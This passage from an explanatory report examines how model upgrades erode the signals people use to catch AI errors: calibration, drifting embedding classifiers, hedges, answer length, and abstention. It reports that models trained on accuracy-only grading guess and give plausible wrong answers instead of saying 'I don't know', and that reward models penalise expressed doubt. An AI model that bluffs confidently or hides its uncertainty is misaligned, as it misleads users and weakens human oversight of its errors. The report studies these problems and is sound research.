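| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 → 73.0 | 4.3 → 24.2 | 16.4 → 21.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 → 13.7 | 13.3 → 19.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 → 58.1 | 6.2 → 42.1 | 2.1 → 65.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 → 24.5 | 4.3 → 31.8 |

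Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. In each family, the smaller post-trained model had the larger error on both measures, which fits the suspicion that size played a part at Variance. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a less accurate model's confidence can exceed its accuracy by a larger margin.

In the same experiments, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the probability of "true" by about 16 points on average and the calibration error by about 10. A moderation system could use this as a partial remedy by presenting the model's verdict back to it as somebody else's, though better calibration wouldn't necessarily help the system find the invented violations.

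*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, offers an explanation for the damage. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer 70% on a set of two-option questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would cut that to 0.673. The paper argues that pre-training makes such easy improvements, so the model becomes calibrated as a by-product.

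Training for reward lacks this correction. In a simplified version, the model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and the likelier option is right 60% of the time. If the model picks that option 60% of the time, it earns 0.52 points per question on average, and if it always picks that option, it earns 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model towards full confidence even though it is still wrong on 40% of the questions. Real post-training usually limits how far the model can move, so it rarely becomes fully confident.

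Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea in more than 650 experiments. They asked each question 50 times, grouped the replies by meaning and used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. Models that had only been pre-trained were well calibrated at nearly every size when they answered directly, but many post-trained models were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of one Mistral model, further training on example answers did little harm to calibration, while training on preferences between answers did a lot. But on school mathematics problems, post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident.

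Repeated sampling doesn't require log probs, so a deployer can use it with models that don't provide them. It wouldn't have restored Variance's signal, though, because a model that gives "true" a probability of 100% will answer "true" 50 times out of 50.

### Why poor calibration does not explain the loss

GPT-4o was overconfident too, so overconfidence alone may not explain the lost signal, though the evidence above makes it a plausible cause. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a calibration error of 21.23% for GPT-4o on medical exam questions, yet Variance found that model's probabilities useful.

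The two facts are compatible because a threshold depends on ranking. ROC-AUC, a standard measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. If right answers always get 99.9% confidence and wrong ones always get 98%, the model is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 99% catches every error.

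Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider ranking less useful for deployment than calibration. But ranking seems more useful to a monitor who has to choose which outputs to check, since even a perfectly calibrated model can report the same confidence for every answer. Calibration matters more when somebody uses the confidence value itself, for instance to decide whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable.

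Temperature scaling, a form of recalibration, can fix a model that has become more confident in all its answers, but it can't separate answers that all have the same probability. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. For a true-or-false verdict, this makes every answer less extreme but leaves their order unchanged. Luo and colleagues used it to cut GPT-4o's calibration error to 6.99%. They chose the constant without labelled answers, by matching GPT-4o's confidence to a pre-trained model's on questions where the two agreed.

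A deployer should check the unrounded values before giving up on a flat confidence signal. In OpenAI's Lovelace example, two answers that both appear as 100.0% have log probabilities of about −0.0000003 and −0.0000008, so they could still be ranked. The deployer would need to test whether differences that small correlate with errors.

Providers publish little that would help. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families or releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None gave calibration results, though all listed scores on dozens of other tests.

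### Safety classifiers that read a model's internal representations

Some monitors use a model's internals instead of its answer. A model represents each text as an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers. A deployer with access to these numbers can train a small classifier on them, for example to spot abusive comments. If the deployer then updates the model but keeps the old classifier, the new embeddings may differ from the ones the classifier was trained on.

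In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such shifts. They used two small Qwen models to produce embeddings of online comments, trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of 7,000 comments, and then added increasing amounts of noise to the embeddings of 2,000 other comments. The ROC-AUC was 85% to 90% without noise, but fell to 49.75%, no better than guessing, at a noise level of 0.028.

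The classifier's confidence hardly reflected this. It averaged 85% before the noise and 73% after, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 80%. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, and its confidence rises as the sum gets further from zero in either direction. Noise can move the sum from well above zero to well below it, which reverses the verdict but leaves the confidence high. An operator who watched only average confidence could see a small drop and not realize that the classifier had become useless.

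Sahoo and colleagues simulated these shifts with noise rather than testing real version changes. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that they don't know how large real shifts are. Their noise was also larger than they describe. They equate a level of 0.02 with about one degree of rotation, but in the version with random noise, it turns the embedding by roughly 30 degrees. Their formula adds an independent error of that typical size to each of the embedding's 896 numbers, so the combined error has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, while the embedding itself has a length of 1. By the same arithmetic, a level of 0.01 turns the embedding by about 17 degrees. The classifier lost less than 5% of its ROC-AUC at that level, so it was sturdier than the headline result suggests.

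Another of their simulations moves every embedding by the same small amount in the same direction. That should add nearly the same constant to every total and barely affect the ranking, but they report a collapse here too, which is hard to reconcile with their formula.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, makes toxic and harmless comments harder to tell apart. But they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter model without it to a 4-billion-parameter model with it, so size could account for the difference. Their advice to retrain such classifiers with every model update is still sensible, because a classifier's weights refer to positions in one model's embedding, and nothing ensures that a new model will keep the same information in those positions. If the new embedding has a different length, the deployer will at least notice the problem, because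 the old classifier won't run.

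## Hedged wording and answer length as clues to error

Most people who use a language model see only the text of its answers, not its embeddings or token probabilities. Hedged wording and unusual length are easy to notice in that text. Losing one of these cues in an upgrade does harm only if the cue helped identify errors and somebody acted on it. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately. People respond strongly to hedges, even though hedges are often a weak guide to error. Length is a better guide in some tasks, but readers can easily take a long answer as a good sign.

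### How people respond to hedges

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 404 people in the United States to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions whose answers few non-specialists would know. Everyone could search the web, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. These were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. Another saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half the answers. The third saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half.

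| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure.

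Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. People's accuracy rose anyway, probably because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra caution helped. People who had to rely on their own research got 74.2% of the questions right, while the AI got 50%.

A more accurate AI would change the result. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When it was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. If a is the AI's accuracy and these effects stay the same, the loss and the gain cancel out when:

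3.0a = 8.4(1 − a)

This gives a value of about 74% for a, the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right more often than that, random first-person hedges would make people less accurate. The exact figure means little, because the estimates come from an exploratory analysis and people would probably treat a more reliable AI differently. But the calculation shows why a good model's hedges have to be more common on wrong answers to be useful.

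The first-person hedges may also have made people warier of the whole system. When a wrong answer had no hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges on other answers got the question right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. The figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough. If the effect is real, an upgrade that removes hedges could make people less careful even with answers the old model would not have hedged.

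People checked only some of the hedged answers, not all of them as assumed in the earlier arithmetic. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Even when a wrong answer carried a first-person hedge, they did worse than people without the AI, who got those questions right 64.7% of the time.

Some participants also treated the lack of a hedge as a good sign. One wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured this habit directly. They replaced the boxes in the box-sorting game with questions about obscure capital cities and kept the assistant's name, Marvin. In one version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on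 Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty and about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt. They relied on him about as often after a neutral opening such as "The answer is" as after "I'm certain". So if a model stops hedging, readers are likely to take its plain answers as confident ones.

In other versions, new groups of 25 people saw full answers and got feedback over 50 rounds. When right answers were always worded confidently and wrong ones were always hedged, people made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. The wording was reliable after that, but they made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds. A third group instead saw five right answers with needless hedges, and recovered to 98%.

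The groups were small, and no participant had first learned to use an older, reliable Marvin, so the study did not test an upgrade. Still, it suggests that a period of false confidence can do harm even after the provider has fixed it. The group that saw confident mistakes also became slightly more willing to accept hedged answers, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong.

### Whether hedges track error

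The strong reaction to hedges would be useful if models hedged mainly when they were wrong. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. The researchers then used 48 other prompts, most of which asked the models to express one or the other. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, while hedged answers were right 32% of the time.

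Hedges therefore did track error, but they were rare, appearing in 14% of the answers to these prompts. The paper's other figures imply that the models got roughly 55% of answers wrong, and that hedges appeared in about 17% of wrong answers (the hit rate) and about 10% of correct ones (the false alarm rate). By the earlier arithmetic, a new model that never hedged would leave fewer missed errors than these models if it cut the error rate by more than 17%, so a substantial gain in accuracy would outweigh the loss of such a weak signal.

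Hedges may be rare partly because of post-training. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model, a program trained on people's preferences to score answers during post-training. They gave it questions about capital cities, with replies that contained only an opening phrase and did not name a city. Neutral openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, so the reward model was penalising the wording itself. The bias was much smaller in the human ratings used to train it, where hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred. Training can amplify a small preference like this because the reward model applies it to every answer.

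Asking a model to hedge doesn't solve the problem, because the hedges may not match its own uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, estimated a model's internal confidence by asking it the same question 20 more times. If eight of the new answers contradict the original, its confidence in that answer is 60%. They also had another model rate how decisive the original answer sounded, from 0 to 1. For an answer with one claim:

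faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

The unhedged answer "August 1961" has a decisiveness of 1, so it scores 0.6 if the model's confidence is 0.6. An answer that sounded 60% sure would score 1. To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged the scores with equal weight for each level of confidence. A model that always sounds certain therefore scores 0.5.

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions, scoring how well each model's hedging matched the consistency of its answers. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. When the researchers asked for hedging, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the sets. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently, and stated others flatly even though they gave different answers when asked again.

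Even with a perfect score, a model's hedges could flag only the errors on which its answers vary. If it gives the same wrong date all 20 times, it is fully confident by this measure, so a faithful answer would state the wrong date without hedging.

A model might use hedges in its own way, which a monitor could learn. For example, it might write "perhaps" only when it is 90% sure, which would mislead a new user but could still guide an experienced one. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tested this idea on 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences containing it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in other sentences with the same hedge.

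Within one task, the predictions were fairly good, and the average error for GPT-5 was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.26 when Liu and Cohan applied averages from one task to another. A monitor who has learned what GPT-5's "probably" means in contract questions could therefore misjudge the word in tax questions, even without an upgrade.

Gemini 3.1 Pro looked steadier, with errors of 0.08 within a task and 0.12 across tasks, but its confidence was easy to predict because it barely varied from one hedge to another. Most models ranked their expressions in a fairly similar order across tasks, though much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as an expression. When they left these out, the average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.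 For models like these, a simple rule such as "check anything hedged" seems safer than one that treats "probably" differently from "I think".

One signal can also improve while another gets worse. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared token probabilities, repeated sampling, stated percentages and hedges in 23 open models. Instruction tuning made the token probabilities less well calibrated, which matches the earlier findings on post-training, but it generally improved the calibration of confidence that the models put into words. Terranova and colleagues asked the models to express their confidence, so this result is compatible with the evidence that training discourages hedging. A tuned model may hedge better when asked but still seldom hedge otherwise.

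On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages were the worst. In a smaller test with free-form answers, hedged wording had a lower calibration error than token probabilities (49% compared with 54%) but was still poorly calibrated.

Terranova and colleagues also asked native speakers of seven languages what range of confidence they read into various phrases. The average range in English ran from 39% to 61%, so people disagree with a model, and with each other, about what a hedge means. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than English, French and German speakers did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. The same upgrade could therefore remove a clear warning in one language and a vague one in another. Terranova and colleagues add, citing a 2025 paper by Steyvers, Tejeda and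 colleagues, that hedged wording can still lead users to overestimate a model's confidence.

### When longer answers are more often wrong

The length of an answer can be a clue to error even when the model doesn't choose the right word for its doubt. In the earlier example, the support manager's chatbot rambled when it had not found the policy. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found a similar pattern in 14 models and named it "verbosity compensation".

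The researchers chose questions with correct answers of at most three words and told the models to be as concise as possible. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. Some verbose replies repeated the question, and others were vague or listed several guesses. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model replied "It is very large", but the correct answer was 3,029. When asked which costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the correct answer was bunny costumes.

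Zhang and colleagues scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. This favours long replies, since extra words give more chances of a match. Verbose replies still scored 12 points lower than concise ones on average. The gap was about 20 points on questions about scientific papers and 9 to 13 on the other four question sets. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose replies scored 9 points higher than its concise ones on one set of questions about long documents.

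About 32% of GPT-4o's replies on the scientific papers were verbose. They scored 43.9%, while the concise ones scored 70.2%. If these scores are treated as shares of right answers, a monitor that flagged every verbose reply would have had a hit rate of about 47% and a false alarm rate of about 23%. It would have caught a far larger share of errors than hedges did in the exam questions that Zhou and colleagues used, but with more needless checks. If a successor's replies were all equally short, the monitor could not use this rule, and the successor would have to make almost 50% fewer errors to keep the number of missed errors from rising.

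Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason for the link. When a model is fairly sure of an answer, one opening word stands out, and the reply can end soon after it. When the model is unsure, its probabilities are spread over many words, so it may start with a safe one, perhaps taken from the question, and then have to keep writing to finish the sentence. In four models they examined, uncertainty rose with the length of the reply.

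They also built a program that uses this signal by sending each question to a cheap model first, then to a stronger one if the reply is verbose. Combining Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro this way gave better results than either model alone. But if a deployer later replaced the cheap model with one whose answers were uniformly short, almost no questions would reach the stronger model. No error message would appear, and the deployer's bill would fall.

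Length was also a clue in much longer answers. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, compared right and wrong answers to problems from six mathematics tests. The models, mostly small open ones, wrote out their reasoning. Longer answers were more often wrong, especially above 10,000 tokens. Answers close to the 32,000-token limit were nearly always wrong because they ran out of room, but the pattern also held for answers that finished well before it. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend length as a practical way to identify answers that are likely to be wrong.

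Hard problems probably explain part of the link between length and error, since they take more steps and produce more mistakes. A monitor who only needs to know which answers to check can ignore the cause until an upgrade, when the new model might work through easy problems at length too, or answer hard ones briefly and wrongly. Most of the length is in the reasoning text, which a deployer can measure only if the provider makes it available.

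In other settings, answer length barely predicts error. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the models saw only the question, right answers had a median length of 280 tokens and wrong ones 256. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, and it was in the opposite direction from the other studies. When the models also received a report drawn from a radiology reference collection, the medians were 660 tokens for right answers and 668 for wrong ones.

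This result does not rule out a useful signal in a particular model. Farajiamiri and colleagues pooled the answers of all 34 models, so an accurate model that wrote long answers could cancel out a pattern in a weaker model that wrote shorter ones. The answers were also long enough for ordinary explanation to hide a little padding, whereas Zhang and colleagues had asked for only a few words, which made extra words easy to detect. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that longer answers indicate uncertainty on a new task. The added report also more than doubled the typical answer length. Even with the same model, a rule that flagged answers over 400 tokens would have flagged fewer than half of the answers without the report and more than half with it.

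### Why long answers can reassure readers

Readers who don't know the right answer have to judge a reply by what it contains. A long reply gives them more to judge, and may include definitions, reasons and sources, which are normally signs of careful work. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues assumed the AI was right whenever the title of a linked page gave the same answer. Extra material can reassure readers in this way even if they never open the link.

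Length can be a sign of error and still increase trust. Long answers may be wrong more often because the model pads when it is unsure, but a person reading one answer doesn't see that pattern. She sees a paragraph that looks more thorough than a single line. Only someone who has compared long and short answers with the correct results, or written a program to do so, is likely to use length as a warning. Farajiamiri and colleagues raise the same concern about more detailed answers, which may increase trust without increasing reliability if the detail doesn't track correctness.

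Unlike answer length, a hedge warns readers through its ordinary meaning. Losing hedges is therefore a risk for nearly every reader, while losing the length signal mainly affects programs and experienced monitors. A terser model could be safer for a casual reader, because its wrong answers would include less material that makes them look convincing.

Training on human preferences can also weaken length as a clue to error. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that much of the effect of training on human feedback came from making answers longer. If raters reward length, a model learns to write long answers whether its confidence is high or low. After such training, a rule such as "check anything over 200 words" may still catch most errors, but it also flags more correct answers.

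### Three upgrades of Claude Opus

These cues can change quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Opus 4.8 in May, and Opus 5 later. Each release changed how much the model wrote or how often it expressed doubt.

Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) describes Opus 4.7 as less wordy by default than Opus 4.6, with shorter replies to simple lookups and longer ones to open-ended questions. If the support manager had tuned his 200-word limit on Opus 4.6, after the upgrade it would mostly flag answers to complicated questions. That might still be useful, because complicated questions probably produce more errors, but a confused answer to a simple question could now be short enough to fall under the limit.

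A program that treated heavy token use as a sign of trouble could also start raising alarms with Opus 4.7, even though the model was no less sure of its work. Opus 4.7 has a new tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so the same text can have a different token count. The model also tends to think more at higher effort settings, which control how much work it puts into a task. Anthropic raised the default setting in Claude Code, its programming tool, and moved existing users to it unless they had chosen a setting themselves.

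Anthropic advises anyone who relies on a particular length or style to ask for it in the prompt, preferably with examples. This can make the answers look like the old ones, but it may not restore the warning signal. If a developer asks for 150 words every time, the model has less room to ramble when it is unsure. Asking it to write at length when unsure would replace an accidental signal with a deliberate one, which the developer would then have to test.

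According to Gizmodo's *Claude Got an 'Honesty' Upgrade*, Anthropic said that the next upgrade, Opus 4.8, would point out doubts about its own work more often and make fewer claims that it could not back up. Within days, some users were complaining on Reddit. One called the model "too honest", wrote that every response now came with "a little asterisk", and missed the earlier Claude, which was sometimes wrong and didn't mention it. Another found the model wordy and vehement. Other users praised the change, and Gizmodo's impression was that the critics were not a majority.

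A handful of posts can't show how often Opus 4.8 added a caveat, or whether its caveats fell on the right answers or the wrong ones. But the complaint points to a real problem. Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 answers wrong and flags eight of those 10 with a caveat. If it also flags 5% of its right answers, a user who checks every flagged answer finds the eight errors in about 12 or 13 checks. If it flags 60% of its right answers, she has to check 62 answers to find the same eight. Checking 62 answers at random would find about six errors, so the caveats would hardly help her choose which answers to check, and they wouldn't help at all if every answer had one.

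She would probably stop reading the caveats well before that point. A user whose previous model seldom hedged might therefore gain a signal at first and then lose it through fatigue, even though the new model's behaviour stayed the same. The users who complained had at least noticed the caveats. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people recovered quickly from needless hedges once the wording became reliable, but they had seen only five needless hedges.

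Opus 5 gives longer replies by default, which again changed how length should be read as a clue to error. A limit tuned on Opus 4.7 would flag many ordinary replies. The corrections that Opus 5 narrates could become a new informal warning signal, because a passage where the model takes back a statement is a natural place to look for errors. They could also be a good sign if the model has just fixed the mistake. A deployer would have to compare answers with and without corrections to find out which is more common.

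Some deployers will prefer to cut the extra text. Anthropic's sample prompt for Opus 5 asks for short disclaimers and caveats, which is reasonable in a customer-service tool, where long caveats can bury the answer. But a short caveat may not work as well as a long one. "I'm not sure this covers rented equipment" gives a reader a reason to check a particular point, while "terms may vary" could appear under any answer. Kim and colleagues found a clear effect on accuracy only for first-person hedges, so a prompt that makes the wording impersonal might keep the caveat but lose much of its effect. They recommend testing such wording with users before release. A deployer that already has a prompt for shortening caveats would therefore need to test it again with each new model, since an instruction that removed only clutter from the old model's answers could remove the only expression of doubt from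 the new model's.

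## From refusals and non-answers to plausible wrong answers

Avoidance covers any response that, unlike a hedged answer, fails to answer the question, including refusals, evasions and unusable text. It is a nuisance, but few people mistake it for a right answer, so it rarely leads to a missed error. Early language models avoided questions often, mostly by accident. In later models, wrong answers that looked sensible replaced much of this avoidance.

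The main evidence comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 study in Nature by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues. (Lexin Zhou, its first author, is not the Zhou who tested hedges on capital cities.) The study's 32 models date from 2020 to 2023, so its results describe older models.

### How wrong answers replaced avoidance

Ten of the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA family and twelve to BLOOM, an open scientific project. Some were "raw" models that had only learned to predict text, and others had gone through post-training. Zhou and colleagues gave them five sets of tasks:

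- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another city
- answering multiple-choice science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming text, for example by pulling the domain out of an email address

Each question came in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. The researchers scored every answer as correct, avoidant or incorrect. Raw models often avoided a question by continuing the text with something that was not an answer. Post-trained models were more likely to say they didn't know. Nobody designed the stray text as a warning, but any reader could see from it that the model had failed.

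If a is the share of avoidant answers and i the share of incorrect ones, then i/(a + i) is the share of failures that are wrong answers. Here is an invented upgrade:

| Per 100 questions | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 65 |
| Avoidant (a) | 45 | 5 |
| Incorrect (i) | 15 | 30 |
| i/(a + i) | 25% | 86% |

The new model fails on 35 questions instead of 60, but it gives twice as many wrong answers. Even someone who ignores the avoidant responses is slightly worse off, because 32% of the new model's actual answers are wrong, compared with 27% of the old model's.

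The measure, i/(a + i), fits the earlier arithmetic of missed errors. If avoidant and incorrect responses both count as errors, avoidance as a warning signal has a hit rate of a/(a + i) and misses the remaining i/(a + i). Unlike most informal signals, it produces no false alarms, because an avoidant response is never a correct answer. But the measure doesn't show how often a model fails. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong one would score 100%, the worst possible score.

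In the GPT family, avoidance fell steeply from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, a post-trained model from 2022. It rose slightly with GPT-3.5-turbo and almost vanished with GPT-4. Both correct and incorrect answers became more common. The shift was smaller in the LLaMA family. José Hernández-Orallo, who led the project, told Nature that models "are answering almost everything these days", according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*.

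Nine of the LLaMA and BLOOM models came both with and without post-training, which helped to separate its effect from that of size. Post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Among models without post-training, larger ones gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

Few deployers moved straight from a raw GPT-3 model to GPT-4. A more typical upgrade was from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4, and most of the avoidance had already disappeared by GPT-3.5-turbo. The study therefore shows the drop in avoidance over several generations of models, which is larger than the drop a deployer would have seen in one upgrade.

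### Avoidance and difficult questions

Avoidance would have been even more useful if models had avoided mainly the questions they were likely to get wrong. To test this, Zhou and colleagues scored each question from 0 to 100 by how likely people thought an average person was to fail it. For example, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35.

The models answered correctly less often as the questions got harder, but mostly did not avoid answering more often. The exceptions were weak and scattered, such as the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science. A user could not assume that a model would decline questions it could not answer correctly.

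Users also could not rely on the models to answer easy questions correctly. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right in any of the task sets, after adjusting for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. A model that can add 50-digit numbers may still fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and a user who has seen it add the long numbers has little reason to check the short sum. Current models do much better on simple questions but still make mistakes. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

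A question's difficulty is still a usable clue to whether the model's answer is wrong. An upgrade can't remove this clue because it comes from the task and not the model, like the colour of the boxes in the game with Marvin. But the clue gets weaker if a new model corrects the errors on hard questions first and still fails on easy ones.

The post-trained models also gave steadier results when the researchers reworded a question. This is an improvement, but it may weaken a common informal check, asking again in different words to see whether the answer changes. The study doesn't settle this because the researchers recorded only whether an answer stayed in the same category. Two answers could both be categorized as wrong and still differ enough to reveal the error.

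### How often people accepted the wrong answers

Plausible wrong answers would do less harm if people could recognise them. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked participants recruited online through Prolific to mark each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to choose "unsure". The dangerous mistake was marking an incorrect answer as correct.

Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions or to a fairly wide range of anagrams, which anyone can check by redoing a short sum or comparing the letters of two words. On other tasks they often accepted wrong answers. They could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more answers to those questions, even though more of the answers were wrong.

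Futurism reports that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of answers. This range covers all misjudgments, not just wrong answers accepted as correct. If the same range applied to wrong answers alone, people who checked every answer would still accept between 3 and 12 of the new model's 30 wrong answers in the invented upgrade, and between 1.5 and 6 of the old model's.

The participants were mostly not experts, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry. But the participants were asked to judge every output, and ordinary users are not. The study also left out models that use tools or reason at length before they answer. A model with a calculator should have little trouble with long additions, so the addition results in particular are out of date.

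### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for why models guess instead of saying "I don't know". They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. The student should never leave a blank, because even a poor guess has some chance of earning the point. Most tests of language models use the same marking scheme, and developers want their models to do well on these tests.

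Suppose two models can answer the same 60 questions out of 100 and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60, while the second guesses and scores 64 on average, with 36 wrong answers. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks the second model higher. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes a table in which nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know".

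Models can give plausible wrong answers even when told not to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points and p is the chance of being right, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is more than zero only when:

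p > k/(1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score. With a one-point penalty, guessing raises it only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a nine-point penalty, only when it is more than 90% likely. In the example, a one-point penalty would lower the guessing model's score from 64 to 28, while the other model's score would stay at 60.

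This argument identifies an incentive but doesn't measure how much of the guessing it causes. It can't explain all of Zhou and colleagues' findings, because larger raw models also gave more wrong answers, and those models had no post-training that could have taught them to guess. Kalai and colleagues explain errors in raw models separately, arguing that a model that learns to imitate text will produce plausible falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Human preferences probably contribute too, as they do to the loss of hedges. Zhou and colleagues also point out that some developers tried to build models that were never evasive.

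### Abstention in the models of 2026

Since late 2025, tests that count wrong answers separately from abstentions have shown that the trend has reversed sharply in some models but not in others.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test consists of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer cancels out a right one and an abstention counts as zero. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. This is the same as i/(a + i), except that partly correct answers are counted with abstentions.

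When the test came out in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released that month, had a hallucination rate of 88%. In spring 2026, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 17%. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

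The new version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the hallucination rate counts only failures, and nearly every model got the easy questions right, so removing them is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4% or 11%.

Other leading models still guess a lot. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding hallucinations, as *Behold Mythos!* reports. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68%, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have given wrong answers to about 22% of the questions. The same kind of calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best net score, 54, gives these approximate results:

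| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly right | 37 | 10 |
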